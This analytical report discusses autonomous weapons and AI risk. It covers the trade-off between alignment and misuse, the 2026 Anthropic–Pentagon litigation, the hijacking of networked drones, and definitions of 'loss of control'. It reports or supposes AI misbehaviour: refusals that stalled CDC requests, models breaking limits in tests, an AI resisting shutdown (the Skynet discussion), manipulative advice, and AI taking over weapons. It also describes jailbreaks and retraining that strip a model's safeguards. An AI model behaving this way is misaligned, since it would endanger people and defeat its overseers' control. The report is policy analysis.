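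A drone that only recognises shapes could not refuse to attack the villagers in the valley, because it does not understand what a village is. To refuse for the right reason, a system would have to understand who the people were and what the attack was for. Aguirre suspects that fighting lawfully may require an AI with the general abilities of a human. If so, the weapons best able to recognise an atrocity would also be able to plan, and could therefore pursue goals of their own. Engineers could build in cruder refusals that need no understanding, such as a rule against attacking hospitals marked on a map, but a commander who controls the software can delete the map.

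Even a good judge of orders would often refuse wrongly if unlawful orders were rare. Suppose a system receives 1,000 lawful orders to attack and 10 unlawful ones. It refuses 90% of the unlawful orders, and also 5% of the lawful ones:

share of refusals that are mistaken = lawful orders refused ÷ all refusals = 50 ÷ (50 + 9) ≈ 85%

Officers would soon get used to overriding a weapon's refusals. In an army that gave as many unlawful orders as lawful ones, only about 5% of the refusals would be mistaken, but that army would also have the strongest reason to remove the weapon's ability to refuse. This ability is therefore most useful where the people who give the orders do not control the software.

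Engineers could avoid part of the conflict by letting a weapon decline an order to attack but never an order to stop. Such a weapon might fail to protect someone, but it would have no authority to go on fighting after a ceasefire. The rule suits bombers better than interceptors, because people can also die when a missile isn't shot down, as they did in the barracks in 1991. It also works only if the system accepts orders to stop. A planning system that has learned the wrong goal may not follow a rule in its instructions, so the stop mechanism would have to be outside its control, for example in a separate circuit that cuts power to the weapon.

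### Does aligning AI make misuse easier?

The philosopher Simon Friederich made a more general argument in 2023. A completely aligned AI tries to do whatever its operators want, so if it is powerful enough to dominate everyone else, its operators can use it to do so, and they may want something terrible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung ask whether this conflict between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse is unavoidable. They think a milder version of the argument might apply to current systems too.

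They argue that the conflict between preventing AI takeover and preventing misuse does not follow from the meaning of "aligned". An AI is always aligned with somebody, and if that group included every being whose interests matter morally, there would be no one outside it to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees. A partly aligned system could be safe enough not to seize power and still be hard to misuse. It could also be dangerous in both respects, obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic attack but still inclined to take over.

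They also distinguish an AI whose goals match its users' goals today from one whose goals keep matching as the users' goals change. The difference matters for the drones that practised destroying every enemy vehicle. Engineers would want the system directing the drones to follow the commander's new wishes when a ceasefire begins. But if it follows any change of wishes, the next commander can just as easily turn the drones on civilians.

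Whether a safeguard against one danger worsens the other therefore depends on the method. The table summarises how the main methods affect each danger and largely follows Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung.

| Method | How it works | Effect on unwanted goals | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | People or another AI rate a model's answers, and training favours the preferred ones | Brings behaviour closer to what the trainers want | Makes the model more useful to anyone who gets past its refusals, and lets trainers reward harmful behaviour |
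| Representation engineering | Developers alter the internal activity linked to traits such as honesty or power-seeking | Can make the model less inclined to seek power | Developers can push the same traits the other way |
| Corrigibility | Developers design the system to accept correction from outside | Lets people replace a bad goal | Lets whoever gains control replace a good one |
| Robustness | Developers make behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs | Keeps goals from shifting in new conditions, but can also entrench a bad goal | Makes the model harder to trick |
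| AI control | People monitor and restrict a model in case it is misaligned | Limits the harm it can do | Can help if the monitors know who is using the model, and for what |
| Governance | Governments require outside tests, assign liability and slow races | Usually lowers the risk | Usually lowers the risk |

Training models on feedback can affect both dangers. AI companies use it to make models helpful, honest and harmless, which includes teaching them to refuse dangerous requests. The refusals are the least reliable part. Users keep finding wordings that get around them, known as jailbreaks, and someone who can train the model further can remove them cheaply, leaving a model that is still good at following instructions. The researchers who developed one such method acknowledged in 2022 that it would also make harmful systems easier to train.

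Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment methods probably raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They examined only a few methods, call their conclusion speculative, and don't think the trade-off is a reason to give up on alignment. They favor more work on robustness and AI control, and above all on governance, because measures such as slowing an arms race seldom lower one risk while raising the other.

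There are other reasons to be cautious about the argument that alignment makes misuse easier. Almost anything that makes AI work better, even a better battery, helps people who misuse it. The important comparison is between the misuse that alignment would add and the unwanted goals it would prevent, and nobody has measured either. A lack of alignment is also poor protection against misuse, because a dictator may not know that a planning system has an unwanted goal. He could order a massacre, and the system could carry it out and also do something worse.

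How much alignment research helps a misuser also depends on the misuser's goal. A terrorist who kills at random needs only a simple recognition program, which alignment research does nothing to improve. A leader who wants to replace an army needs systems that will stay loyal for years as the orders change, and better alignment would help a great deal with that. The trade-off is therefore strongest for seizing power and weakest for the kind of drone attack that has already happened.

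### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over who may limit a military AI went to court in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military contract terms had always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. When the Pentagon asked in autumn 2025 for a clause allowing "all lawful uses", Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

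Anthropic had different reasons for its positions on weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given how grave a mistake could be. This is mainly a worry about malfunction. On surveillance, the company worried more about misuse by people. It argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law, so a promise to stay within the law would be too weak. In an essay in January, Amodei called for limits even on democratic governments, to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

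The Pentagon objected to a private company having a say in how it fights. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the military. He gave the company until 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a risk to the military's supply chain or use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and in March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

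Under Secretary Emil Michael argued in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the military would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later said the company had offered to allow exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called for permission at the time. An officer in the middle of a battle could reasonably find that unacceptable.

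Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports an incident that added to the distrust, in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael said the executive's questions made him doubt whether the company would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and the California court found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company did not object to that use of Claude.

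On 27 August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled largely for Anthropic. She found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for criticising it in public and had denied it a fair chance to respond before it acted. The designation before her also rested on a law about the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. Officials had threatened to compel the company to supply Claude, which suggested that they thought Claude essential. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying they were "very close".

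The federal appeals court in Washington, which reviewed the other designation, ruled the opposite way, two to one, on 25 September. The 2018 law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work. The majority, quoted in Bot Mutiny, explained that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

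Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deception and subversion, not at a supplier that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The courts disagree less than the results suggest, because the two laws define the risk differently. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts do disagree about motive. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals court concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

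The evidence favours Anthropic on the fear that it could shut Claude down in the middle of an operation. The company showed, without being contradicted, that it can't see the military's requests to Claude, and that it can't change a model or switch it off once the Pentagon has it. Its limits on use existed only in the contract. By the time of Lin's ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other black-box AI model.

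The majority had a better argument about future versions. Anthropic shapes each new model through training, and the judges reasoned that the Pentagon could not keep using old ones that were "trapped in amber". The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test every new model before use, but a test may miss a refusal that would occur only in battle. In 2025 a safeguard in the commercial version of Claude led it to refuse some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Lin found no sign of malice, but a similar delay during a missile attack could lead to deaths.

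However, every developer has this influence. If the Pentagon replaces Anthropic with a company that accepts all lawful uses, that company's training will still determine how the model behaves. The Pentagon will avoid a contract dispute, but it will still have to find out whether someone has built a secret loyalty or an unwanted goal into the model.

Each side feared control by someone else. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance was meant to restrain the government, and the Pentagon wanted to keep the company from restraining the armed forces. Neither was mainly worried that Claude would pursue its own goals. Yet according to Lin, it is undisputed that such models can diverge from their trainers' goals, and more so when they act with little supervision. If the company can limit how an army uses a model, unelected people gain some power over the army. If it can't, the law and the conscience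 of officials are the main protection against misuse, and Anthropic argued that surveillance law had not kept up.

Both sides accept that the Pentagon may buy from someone else. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the Pentagon could choose not to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Supporters of the designation think this understates the problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) agreed that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But Thayer argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

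Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and Lin's order has set aside the other.

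### Taking over networked weapons

Michael's memo imagined a supplier interfering with weapons from outside. A hacker or an AI system might do the same, and the army's own safeguards could help them. An intruder could steal a commander's credentials and send false orders, or insert a new target profile into a software update. If a language model directs the weapons, an intruder might be able to bypass its limits with a carefully worded message, without breaking any code. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite experiments in which jailbreaks worked on robots controlled by language models.

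An intruder could also steal the model and retrain it elsewhere. The thief would then have the same power over the copy as the designers have over the original, and could use the designers' alignment methods to give it new goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that even the CIA and the National Security Agency have suffered severe breaches.

A takeover by a person is deliberate misuse, but an AI could also take over weapons to pursue an unwanted goal of its own, even if the weapons themselves are too simple to have goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that an AI without a body would act through people or through remotely controlled machines such as drones. No AI is known to have taken over armed drones. But the instrumental argument depends on whether an AI could overpower people, and a large stock of networked weapons that follow orders would make that easier. An army that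 stockpiles such weapons because it fears a human enemy therefore increases the harm a misaligned AI could do.

Networking also raises the risk of losing many drones at once. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, and an intruder has a 1% chance of breaking into any control system the army uses. If each drone has its own control system, the intruder captures about ten drones on average and has practically no chance of capturing 100. If one server controls them all, the intruder has a 1% chance of capturing all 1,000. The average is still ten, so an army that looked only at the average would miss the added risk.

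The safeguards conflict most directly over the radio link. A commander who can reach a drone in flight can call it off if it has made a mistake or if the system directing it has an unwanted goal, but an intruder may be able to use the same link. Removing the link keeps intruders out during the flight but also prevents anyone from recalling the drone.

Engineers could build a receiver that accepts only the order to stop, so that an intruder could ground the drones but not redirect them. Grounding them might still be enough for an enemy who is about to attack, because the defending army would lose its interceptors just when it needed them. A timer that disarms the weapon after an hour has fewer drawbacks. It needs no communication link, and it limits the damage from a hijacker, a fault or an unwanted goal, as long as none of them can reset it. However, a weapon with this timer can't wait long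 for its target, which some armies will not accept.

### When war rushes weapons into use

Armies can test weapons thoroughly in peacetime, when delay costs few lives. In a war, waiting has a price. Suppose a government thinks a new system for directing drones would save 200 of its soldiers a month, and that proper testing would take six months. It also thinks there is a 5% chance of a hidden fault that would kill 5,000 people. It will field the system untested if

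lives saved per month × months of testing > chance of a fault × deaths from the fault

The left side is 1,200 lives and the right side is 250, so the government goes ahead. In peacetime the left side would be close to zero, and the government would wait. Going ahead isn't reckless on the government's own figures, but the 5% is a guess about something only the tests could reveal. If the true chance were 30%, the right side would be 1,500 and waiting would have saved lives. The government may also give less weight to deaths among another country's civilians.

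*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) considers this kind of pressure as one way that wars could lead to a loss of control over AI. It covers wars that are not fought between great powers, including civil wars, proxy wars and a great power's war against a smaller state. Researchers on AI and war have mostly ignored these because they assume that a clash between nuclear-armed rivals is far more dangerous. The paper tests that assumption against the alternative that smaller wars pose a catastrophic risk within a factor of ten of that from great-power war. It examines whether such wars make great-power war more likely, and whether they increase the harm from catastrophic terrorism and from loss of control over advanced AI.

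For loss of control, they describe three routes:

- Under pressure of time and scarce resources, a government deploys a system before it is safe, especially if safety measures would make it slower or less capable.
- A long war wears down a state's institutions, and officials hand intelligence, coordination or decisions to AI because they lack people. A misaligned system would then have more information and power with which to pursue a hidden aim.
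- Problems become harder to notice and stop, because commanders rush to deploy early and many AI systems and people interact in confusing ways.

Kempkey and colleagues raise doubts about each of these routes. Deployment pressure matters only if safety reduces performance and armies value speed over reliability, but commanders usually want weapons that behave predictably. Handing work to AI may do little harm if people keep real oversight, and AI could help observers notice problems sooner. All three routes also require the smaller states or armed groups to obtain very capable AI, and Kempkey and colleagues don't forecast when that might happen. They call this the most speculative of the three hypotheses and leave it for further work.

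They are more confident about the other two. They estimate the risk that a small war turns into a great-power war by multiplying four things:

risk = rate of small wars × share that draw in rival great powers × share of those that escalate × (1 − share that leaders calm down)

The last factor helps explain why they worry about AI speeding up decisions. To use invented figures, if leaders now calm 95% of dangerous crises and faster weapons reduce that to 90%, the share they fail to calm rises from 5% to 10%, which doubles the risk. On terrorism, they argue that armed groups learn practical skills from wars. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and there were 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion for drone training, but the rise came before those reports, and so far human skill has spread rather than AI.

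Kempkey and colleagues find little support for the assumption that smaller wars matter much less, at least where great-power war and terrorism are concerned. The finding is limited because they don't estimate the risk from great-power war, so they can't compare it with the risk from smaller wars. They also estimate only the probability that a risk rises, not the size of the increase.

The war in Ukraine gives some support to the idea that deliberate attacks by one side push the other to depend on machines sooner than it otherwise would. Ukraine is automating its interceptors because so many Russian drones are attacking it. The war does not support the idea that this pressure leads to machines with their own goals, since the interceptors are simple for now and the likely result of haste is a malfunction. But a government deciding whether to let a general AI model direct its drones would face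 the same pressure, and hurried testing could then miss an unwanted goal as well as other faults.

War can also weaken the checks on such decisions from outside the armed forces. In April 2026 the appeals court refused to suspend the designation of Anthropic while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

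## How governments and campaigners have described the danger

The two courts that ruled on Anthropic reached opposite results partly because two laws defined the same risk in different words. Wording matters as much for autonomous weapons. A government that sees the danger as a machine nobody can stop will want to ban such machines, but may not ban cheap drones that a militia could use to attack a village.

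### China's five features

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to the Group of Governmental Experts, proposes that states prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate acceptable ones. It lists five features of an unacceptable weapon. The table applies them to a drone like Russia's V2U, in which Ukrainian engineers found no components for operator control.

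| Feature | What it means in the Chinese paper | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control during the entire task | Yes, if the task begins at launch |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Yes, until the battery runs out |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it looks for particular kinds of target |
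| Evolution | It learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, if its engineers froze the software before the flight, as is usual |

China suggests that states could ban weapons with all five features, with a protocol modeled on the one that bans blinding lasers. The drone has three at most, so the ban would not cover it. A buried landmine, which explodes under anyone heavy enough, has every feature except learning.

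Because the ban would cover only weapons that kill indiscriminately, it would also add little to existing law. International humanitarian law already forbids armies from using weapons that can't be directed at a particular military target, whatever software the weapons run.

The paper's standard for acceptable weapons is much stricter. They must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them "at any time". The drone fails this test because its crew can't reach it in flight, but it isn't unacceptable either, and the paper gives no advice about weapons that fit neither category. A government that took the stricter standard seriously would have to reject every drone that keeps attacking after jamming cuts its link. But China would let each country choose its own measures for regulating acceptable weapons, so no government would have to read the standard that way.

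China had put forward the same five features in 2018. That spring, in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the analyst Elsa Kania (2018) argued that a ban on weapons defined this way could be symbolic while implicitly legitimising everything outside the definition. An army could keep a highly autonomous weapon out of the ban by giving it a shutdown switch or programming it to tell soldiers from civilians.

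Kania was also suspicious of the timing. On 13 April 2018 the Chinese delegation in Geneva called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. On the same day the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The Chinese military's definition was also broader than the delegation's. Its 2011 dictionary of terms describes an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. That description covers a drone that hunts trucks, a kind of weapon the delegation left out.

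Chinese delegates have told researchers that they don't regard their definition as narrow, because technology is advancing so fast that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. The V2U partly supports them, since it appears to fly without any oversight. But this answers only the complaint that nobody could build a weapon with such autonomy. As long as the ban covers only weapons that also kill regardless of target, it will cover almost nothing that armies buy, because few would want such a weapon.

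The definition may still reflect a real fear. Kania describes a Chinese military so centralised that it hesitates to give its own people much freedom, let alone machines. It is also the armed wing of the Communist Party and has to stay loyal to it. One Chinese chatbot disappeared from the internet after answering "No" when someone asked whether it loved the party. Such an army would worry about a weapon that changes its own behaviour even if no foreign critic had raised the subject.

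The paper calls weapons with all five features "anti-human", which is about as close as any government has come in these talks to describing a runaway machine. Yet the ban would probably not cover the most plausible machine of that kind. The planning system that pursued strike reports in the valley could tell villagers from trucks and selected specific victims, so it was not killing regardless of target. Its developers would also have given it an off switch that worked in theory.

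### Britain's machine that understands intent

Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2, the British Ministry of Defence's 2017 publication on unmanned aircraft, applied the word "autonomous" only to a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system could understand what its commander was trying to achieve, choose among several courses of action and carry one out without depending on human oversight. A machine that followed programmed rules was "automated", however complicated the rules. An earlier version, from 2011, had suggested that autonomous systems would in effect be self-aware.

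Suppose a commander wants to stop supplies reaching an enemy town and sends a drone to attack trucks on the road. A soldier who understood the intent might ignore an empty truck on its way back and report that a bridge would make a better target. The drone attacks whatever matches its target profile, so it is automated in the British sense, even though it finds, chooses and attacks the truck by itself.

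Under this definition, Britain could truthfully declare that it had no autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any, while remaining free to buy drones that most other governments would call autonomous. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition differed from the ones those governments used and limited Britain's part in the international debate. By 2023 the government had no working definition, and another Lords committee criticised it for this.

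The objection that the British definition covered only machines nobody had was fair in 2017, but it is weaker now. A general AI model that turns a commander's stated aim into a plan, as the prototype COA-GPT does, at least behaves as if it understood intent. Philosophers can dispute whether it really does, but a regulator would have trouble dismissing the question. The British definition now roughly describes the systems that might pursue their own goals, and it still excludes the simple drones that people are most likely to misuse.

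The capability test in paragraph 25 of the September text avoids this problem, because it doesn't ask what a system understands.

### What campaigners have warned about

Campaigners defined autonomous weapons broadly from the start. In November 2012, the advocacy group Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, a report on weapons that could choose and fire on targets without human intervention. It called on governments to ban these weapons in advance because of the danger to civilians (Human Rights Watch, 2012). It argued mainly that the weapons would lack the human qualities that provide legal and other checks on killing, and that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable, which would weaken the law's power to deter future crimes.

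The first reason covers both error and misuse. A machine may not see that a man is surrendering, and it will not take pity on him if its commander wants him dead. Neither failing requires the machine to have its own goals. But Smith's (2012) news report, *Ban 'killer robots,' rights group urges*, described "Hollywood-style robots able to shoot people without permission from their human handlers". "Without permission" suggests disobedience, unlike "without human intervention", which fits a weapon that does exactly what its user set it to do. The campaigners named their coalition the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which did little to discourage the confusion.

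The coalition began work in April 2013. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, called for national moratoria in May, and in November 117 states agreed to hold a first meeting of experts in Geneva.

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) warned that autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades", and gave the example of armed quadcopters that search for people who meet certain criteria and kill them. More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed by publication day, and the total number of signatories eventually passed 34,000. The central passage, in the copy kept by Stop Killer Robots (2015), argues that the weapons need no rare materials, so major powers will mass-produce them cheaply and they will reach the black market. It names terrorists, dictators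 who want to control their people and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing as buyers. It calls the weapons "ideal for tasks such as assassinations, destabilizing nations, subduing populations" and killing members of one ethnic group.

Every buyer and task on that list involves deliberate misuse of a weapon that works. The signatories hardly mentioned error, and they accepted that AI could make battlefields safer for civilians in other ways. They also left out runaway machines, although The Conversation pointed out at the time that three signatories, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Steve Wozniak, had recently warned that AI might endanger mankind. Wozniak, however, expected people to be fine as the robots' pets. Leaving that danger out probably helped the letter, because researchers who thought superintelligent machines were a fantasy could sign it too. Two years later, the film "Slaughterbots"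 took up the letter's argument about misuse.

Human Rights Watch (2024) gave more room to human dignity. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, it objected that autonomous weapons "boil human targets down to data points", and quoted Heyns's complaint that people become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". The argument is that killing a person with any respect for their dignity requires someone to consider whether that person has to die. A machine can't consider this, so it wrongs the person it kills even if the target is lawful and the shot accurate.

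Soldiers can reply that an artillery crew shelling a map square doesn't think about the individuals in it either, and few people call artillery an offence against dignity. A defender of the dignity argument can answer that the crew at least picks the place and the moment, which the user of an autonomous weapon does not. That is a difference of degree, and it seems too small to support a complete ban in war. The argument is much stronger for policing, where an officer may kill only as a last resort and so has to judge each case. Bonnie Docherty, the report's lead author, predicts in *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, that the weapons will spread to law enforcement and border control.

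Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, quoted by DIGIT, called the removal of human control from the use of force "a grave threat to humanity" and compared it to climate change. She was talking about what governments choose to delegate to machines. She didn't suggest that the machines would revolt, although some of the campaign's language, like hers, sounds like a warning about runaway AI.

By the CCW review conference in November 2026, campaigners had combined most of these arguments. NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) quotes Georgia Haines, a Red Cross legal adviser, who feared that autonomous weapons would not recognise when a soldier was wounded or trying to surrender. Rights groups warned that cheap technology would reach terrorists and the police of repressive states. In theory, somebody could program a swarm to kill everyone who wore a red sweater, carried a poster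 or spoke a certain language. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that letting such weapons kill would cross "a moral red line".

*Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes a programme director at Amnesty International as saying that autonomous weapons were "no longer a hypothetical future threat". The conference ended without what the ICRC (2026) called a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stanciuc (2026) then repeated the old point about accountability in the headline *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

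The balance between the arguments has therefore changed more than once:

| Statement | Deliberate misuse | Error | Dignity and accountability | Runaway machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, 2012 | Some | Much | Much | None |
| Researchers' letter, 2015 | Nearly all | Little | None | None |
| Human Rights Watch, 2024 | Some | Some | Much | None |
| Arguments before the November 2026 conference | Much | Much | Some | None |

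The ratings are rough because one argument can serve two purposes, but the last column is easier to fill in. That month the Stop Killer Robots website had pages on race, gender, young people, technology workers and "digital dehumanisation", but no headings about machines with their own goals.

Campaigners have good reasons for saying little about machines with their own goals. They work from the law of war and human rights law, which deal with what people do to one another. The drones they want to restrict have no goals, and delegates who already suspect that campaigners' fears come from films would be quick to point this out. But as a result, diplomats have heard little from campaigners about general AI models that plan missions, which could realistically have unwanted goals.

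### The dispute over the Terminator

The film they usually have in mind is *The Terminator*, with its red-eyed metal skeleton carrying a gun. Stuart Russell, who helped make "Slaughterbots", complained in a 2021 BBC Reith Lecture that journalists put this picture on almost every article about autonomous weapons. He thinks it persuades readers that the weapons are science fiction, when companies already sell them, and that a weapon has to become conscious and hate humanity before it is dangerous.

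Russell takes the idea of runaway machines seriously, and his book *Human Compatible* is about the difficulty of keeping advanced AI aligned with human values. The objection to the picture is that it directs this fear at the wrong kind of machine. A quadcopter with a recognition program is dangerous because it will follow a murderer's instructions, and readers watching for signs of rebellion will think it harmless.

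Pat Pataranutaporn, a technologist at MIT, rejects the Terminator image for another reason. In MIT Media Lab's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?*, Pataranutaporn argues that the Terminator is not the most dangerous kind of AI, "because its evil intent is obvious", and that people should worry more about AI that seems friendly and subtly manipulates them. In war, such a model might recommend scorched-earth tactics, as the shortest way to victory, to officers who have come to like and trust it. This is a reason to expect a less visible danger than the one in the film, but an AI that manipulates its users might well have unwanted goals too.

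Others think researchers lose a useful comparison when they tell the public that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator*. *AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the two are alike in the way that matters, because in both a very capable AI pursues a goal people don't want and overpowers them. People who hear that the comparison is absurd may conclude that researchers are worried about something milder. The journalist Matthew Yglesias has also defended comparisons with Skynet, the military computer network that commands the robots in the films.

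In comparisons between autonomous weapons and the Terminator films, Skynet is a more apt example than the robots. In the second film, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war to stop them. Apart from Skynet's consciousness, this illustrates the instrumental argument that a system with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not then achieve that goal. An unwanted goal is also most likely to arise in a system like Skynet, which directs the weapons, rather than in the robots that carry out its orders.

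The two camps have different machines in mind, so neither is wrong. Russell's complaint is right about nearly everything armies now use, and the British definition shows what can happen when officials reserve the word "autonomous" for something close to the machines in *The Terminator*. Defenders of the comparison have a stronger case than in 2022, now that models have broken explicit limits in tests to finish a task. Even so, Skynet would be a poor guide to a treaty, since no existing model could do what Skynet does and most of the weapons a treaty would cover don't have a model directing them.

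### Three meanings of "loss of control"

People who avoid references to the Terminator often use the phrase "loss of control" instead. It sounds more sober but is no clearer, because it can mean at least three different things in documents about weapons and AI.

An enemy may take control of an autonomous weapon. In 2017 a group of AI and robotics companies sent *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, which warned of "weapons hacked to behave in undesirable ways". This would be deliberate misuse by the enemy, even though the weapon's owner has lost control of it.

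A weapon may exceed its orders without outside interference. China's 2018 position paper, which Kania quotes, recommended interaction between people and machines to prevent "indiscriminate killing and maiming … caused by breakaway from human control". The phrase doesn't specify what causes the breakaway, so it could cover both a drone that mistakes a farm trailer for a truck and a planning system that ignores a ceasefire because its goal is to destroy every vehicle.

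In the third meaning, humanity loses power to AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, who describe people becoming "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This could happen gradually as the economy, culture and governments come to depend on AI and respond less to what people want, even if no weapon malfunctions or acts against orders.

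Campaigners use similar words with yet another meaning. Human Rights Watch (2022) warned of the "loss of meaningful human control over the use of force", by which it meant much the same as the ICRC does. This loss can occur even when the weapon works as intended.

Three ministers could therefore sign the same statement against loss of control and plan different responses. One would pay for better encryption, another would demand a stop switch, and the third would limit how much of the government's work AI may do. Specialists misunderstand one another in the same way. One definition that Chin and colleagues quote covers "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI". A drone with only a recognition program isn't general-purpose, so it couldn't cause a loss of control in that sense. Chin and colleagues also report that the AI company xAI divides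 the major risks of AI into malicious use and loss of control. A hijacked drone would count as malicious use under that division, but a defence official might call it loss of control.

Chin and colleagues think the trouble starts earlier, because writers discuss losing control without explaining what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires four things, each of which a commander with autonomous weapons could lack:

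- The commander must be able to set goals and change them. Someone who can't recall drones after a ceasefire has lost this ability.
- There must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A commander whose radio link is down can't see what the drones are doing or intervene.
- The commander needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, including enough time. Two fleets that retaliate every 20 seconds leave none.
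- The parts of the system must have goals that fit the commander's. A planner that pursues strike reports does not.

Only the last of these requires anything like a machine with its own goals, which supports Chin and colleagues' claim that people can lose control to AI that falls far short of superintelligence. They add that people can lose control without AI gaining it, since disruption can be enough.

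Their definition also requires specifying whose control is at stake. The militia commander who sends drones to kill the villagers is in full control, having set a goal and reliably achieved it. The villagers have lost control because the attack defeats their goal of staying alive. Someone who asks only whether humans control the weapon would therefore see no problem with the massacre.

This definition is so broad that almost any failure counts as a loss of control. Chin and colleagues accept that the potential for losing control in their sense has long existed, and a general who loses a battle fought with muskets has also lost control by their definition. An investigator could use their four conditions to find out what went wrong in an attack, but a diplomat drafting a weapons ban would still need a narrower test to decide which weapons it covers.

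## What the draft rules do about each danger

The rules that diplomats have drafted in Geneva are specific bans and duties, which can be sorted by the danger each would reduce. They do not mention "loss of control". Most of their provisions against deliberate misuse are already law. More clauses address malfunction than any other danger, and only one directly addresses a machine that departs from its orders.

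### The draft of December 2025

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems spent three years on the subject, working from a "rolling text" that its chair kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025 contains all the main clauses.

| Clause | Danger it mainly addresses | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on attacking civilians | Deliberate misuse | Repeats a rule that murderers already break |
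| Ban on use where nobody can anticipate and limit the effects | Malfunction | Depends on what the user is able to foresee |
| No making, stockpiling or transfer of weapons that nobody can use lawfully | Misuse and malfunction | Most weapons have some lawful use |
| Responsible chain of command, with a human assessing legality | Misuse and malfunction | The chain of command may have ordered the massacre |
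| Limits on target types, area, duration and number of attacks | All three | Gives no figures, and the user sets the limits |
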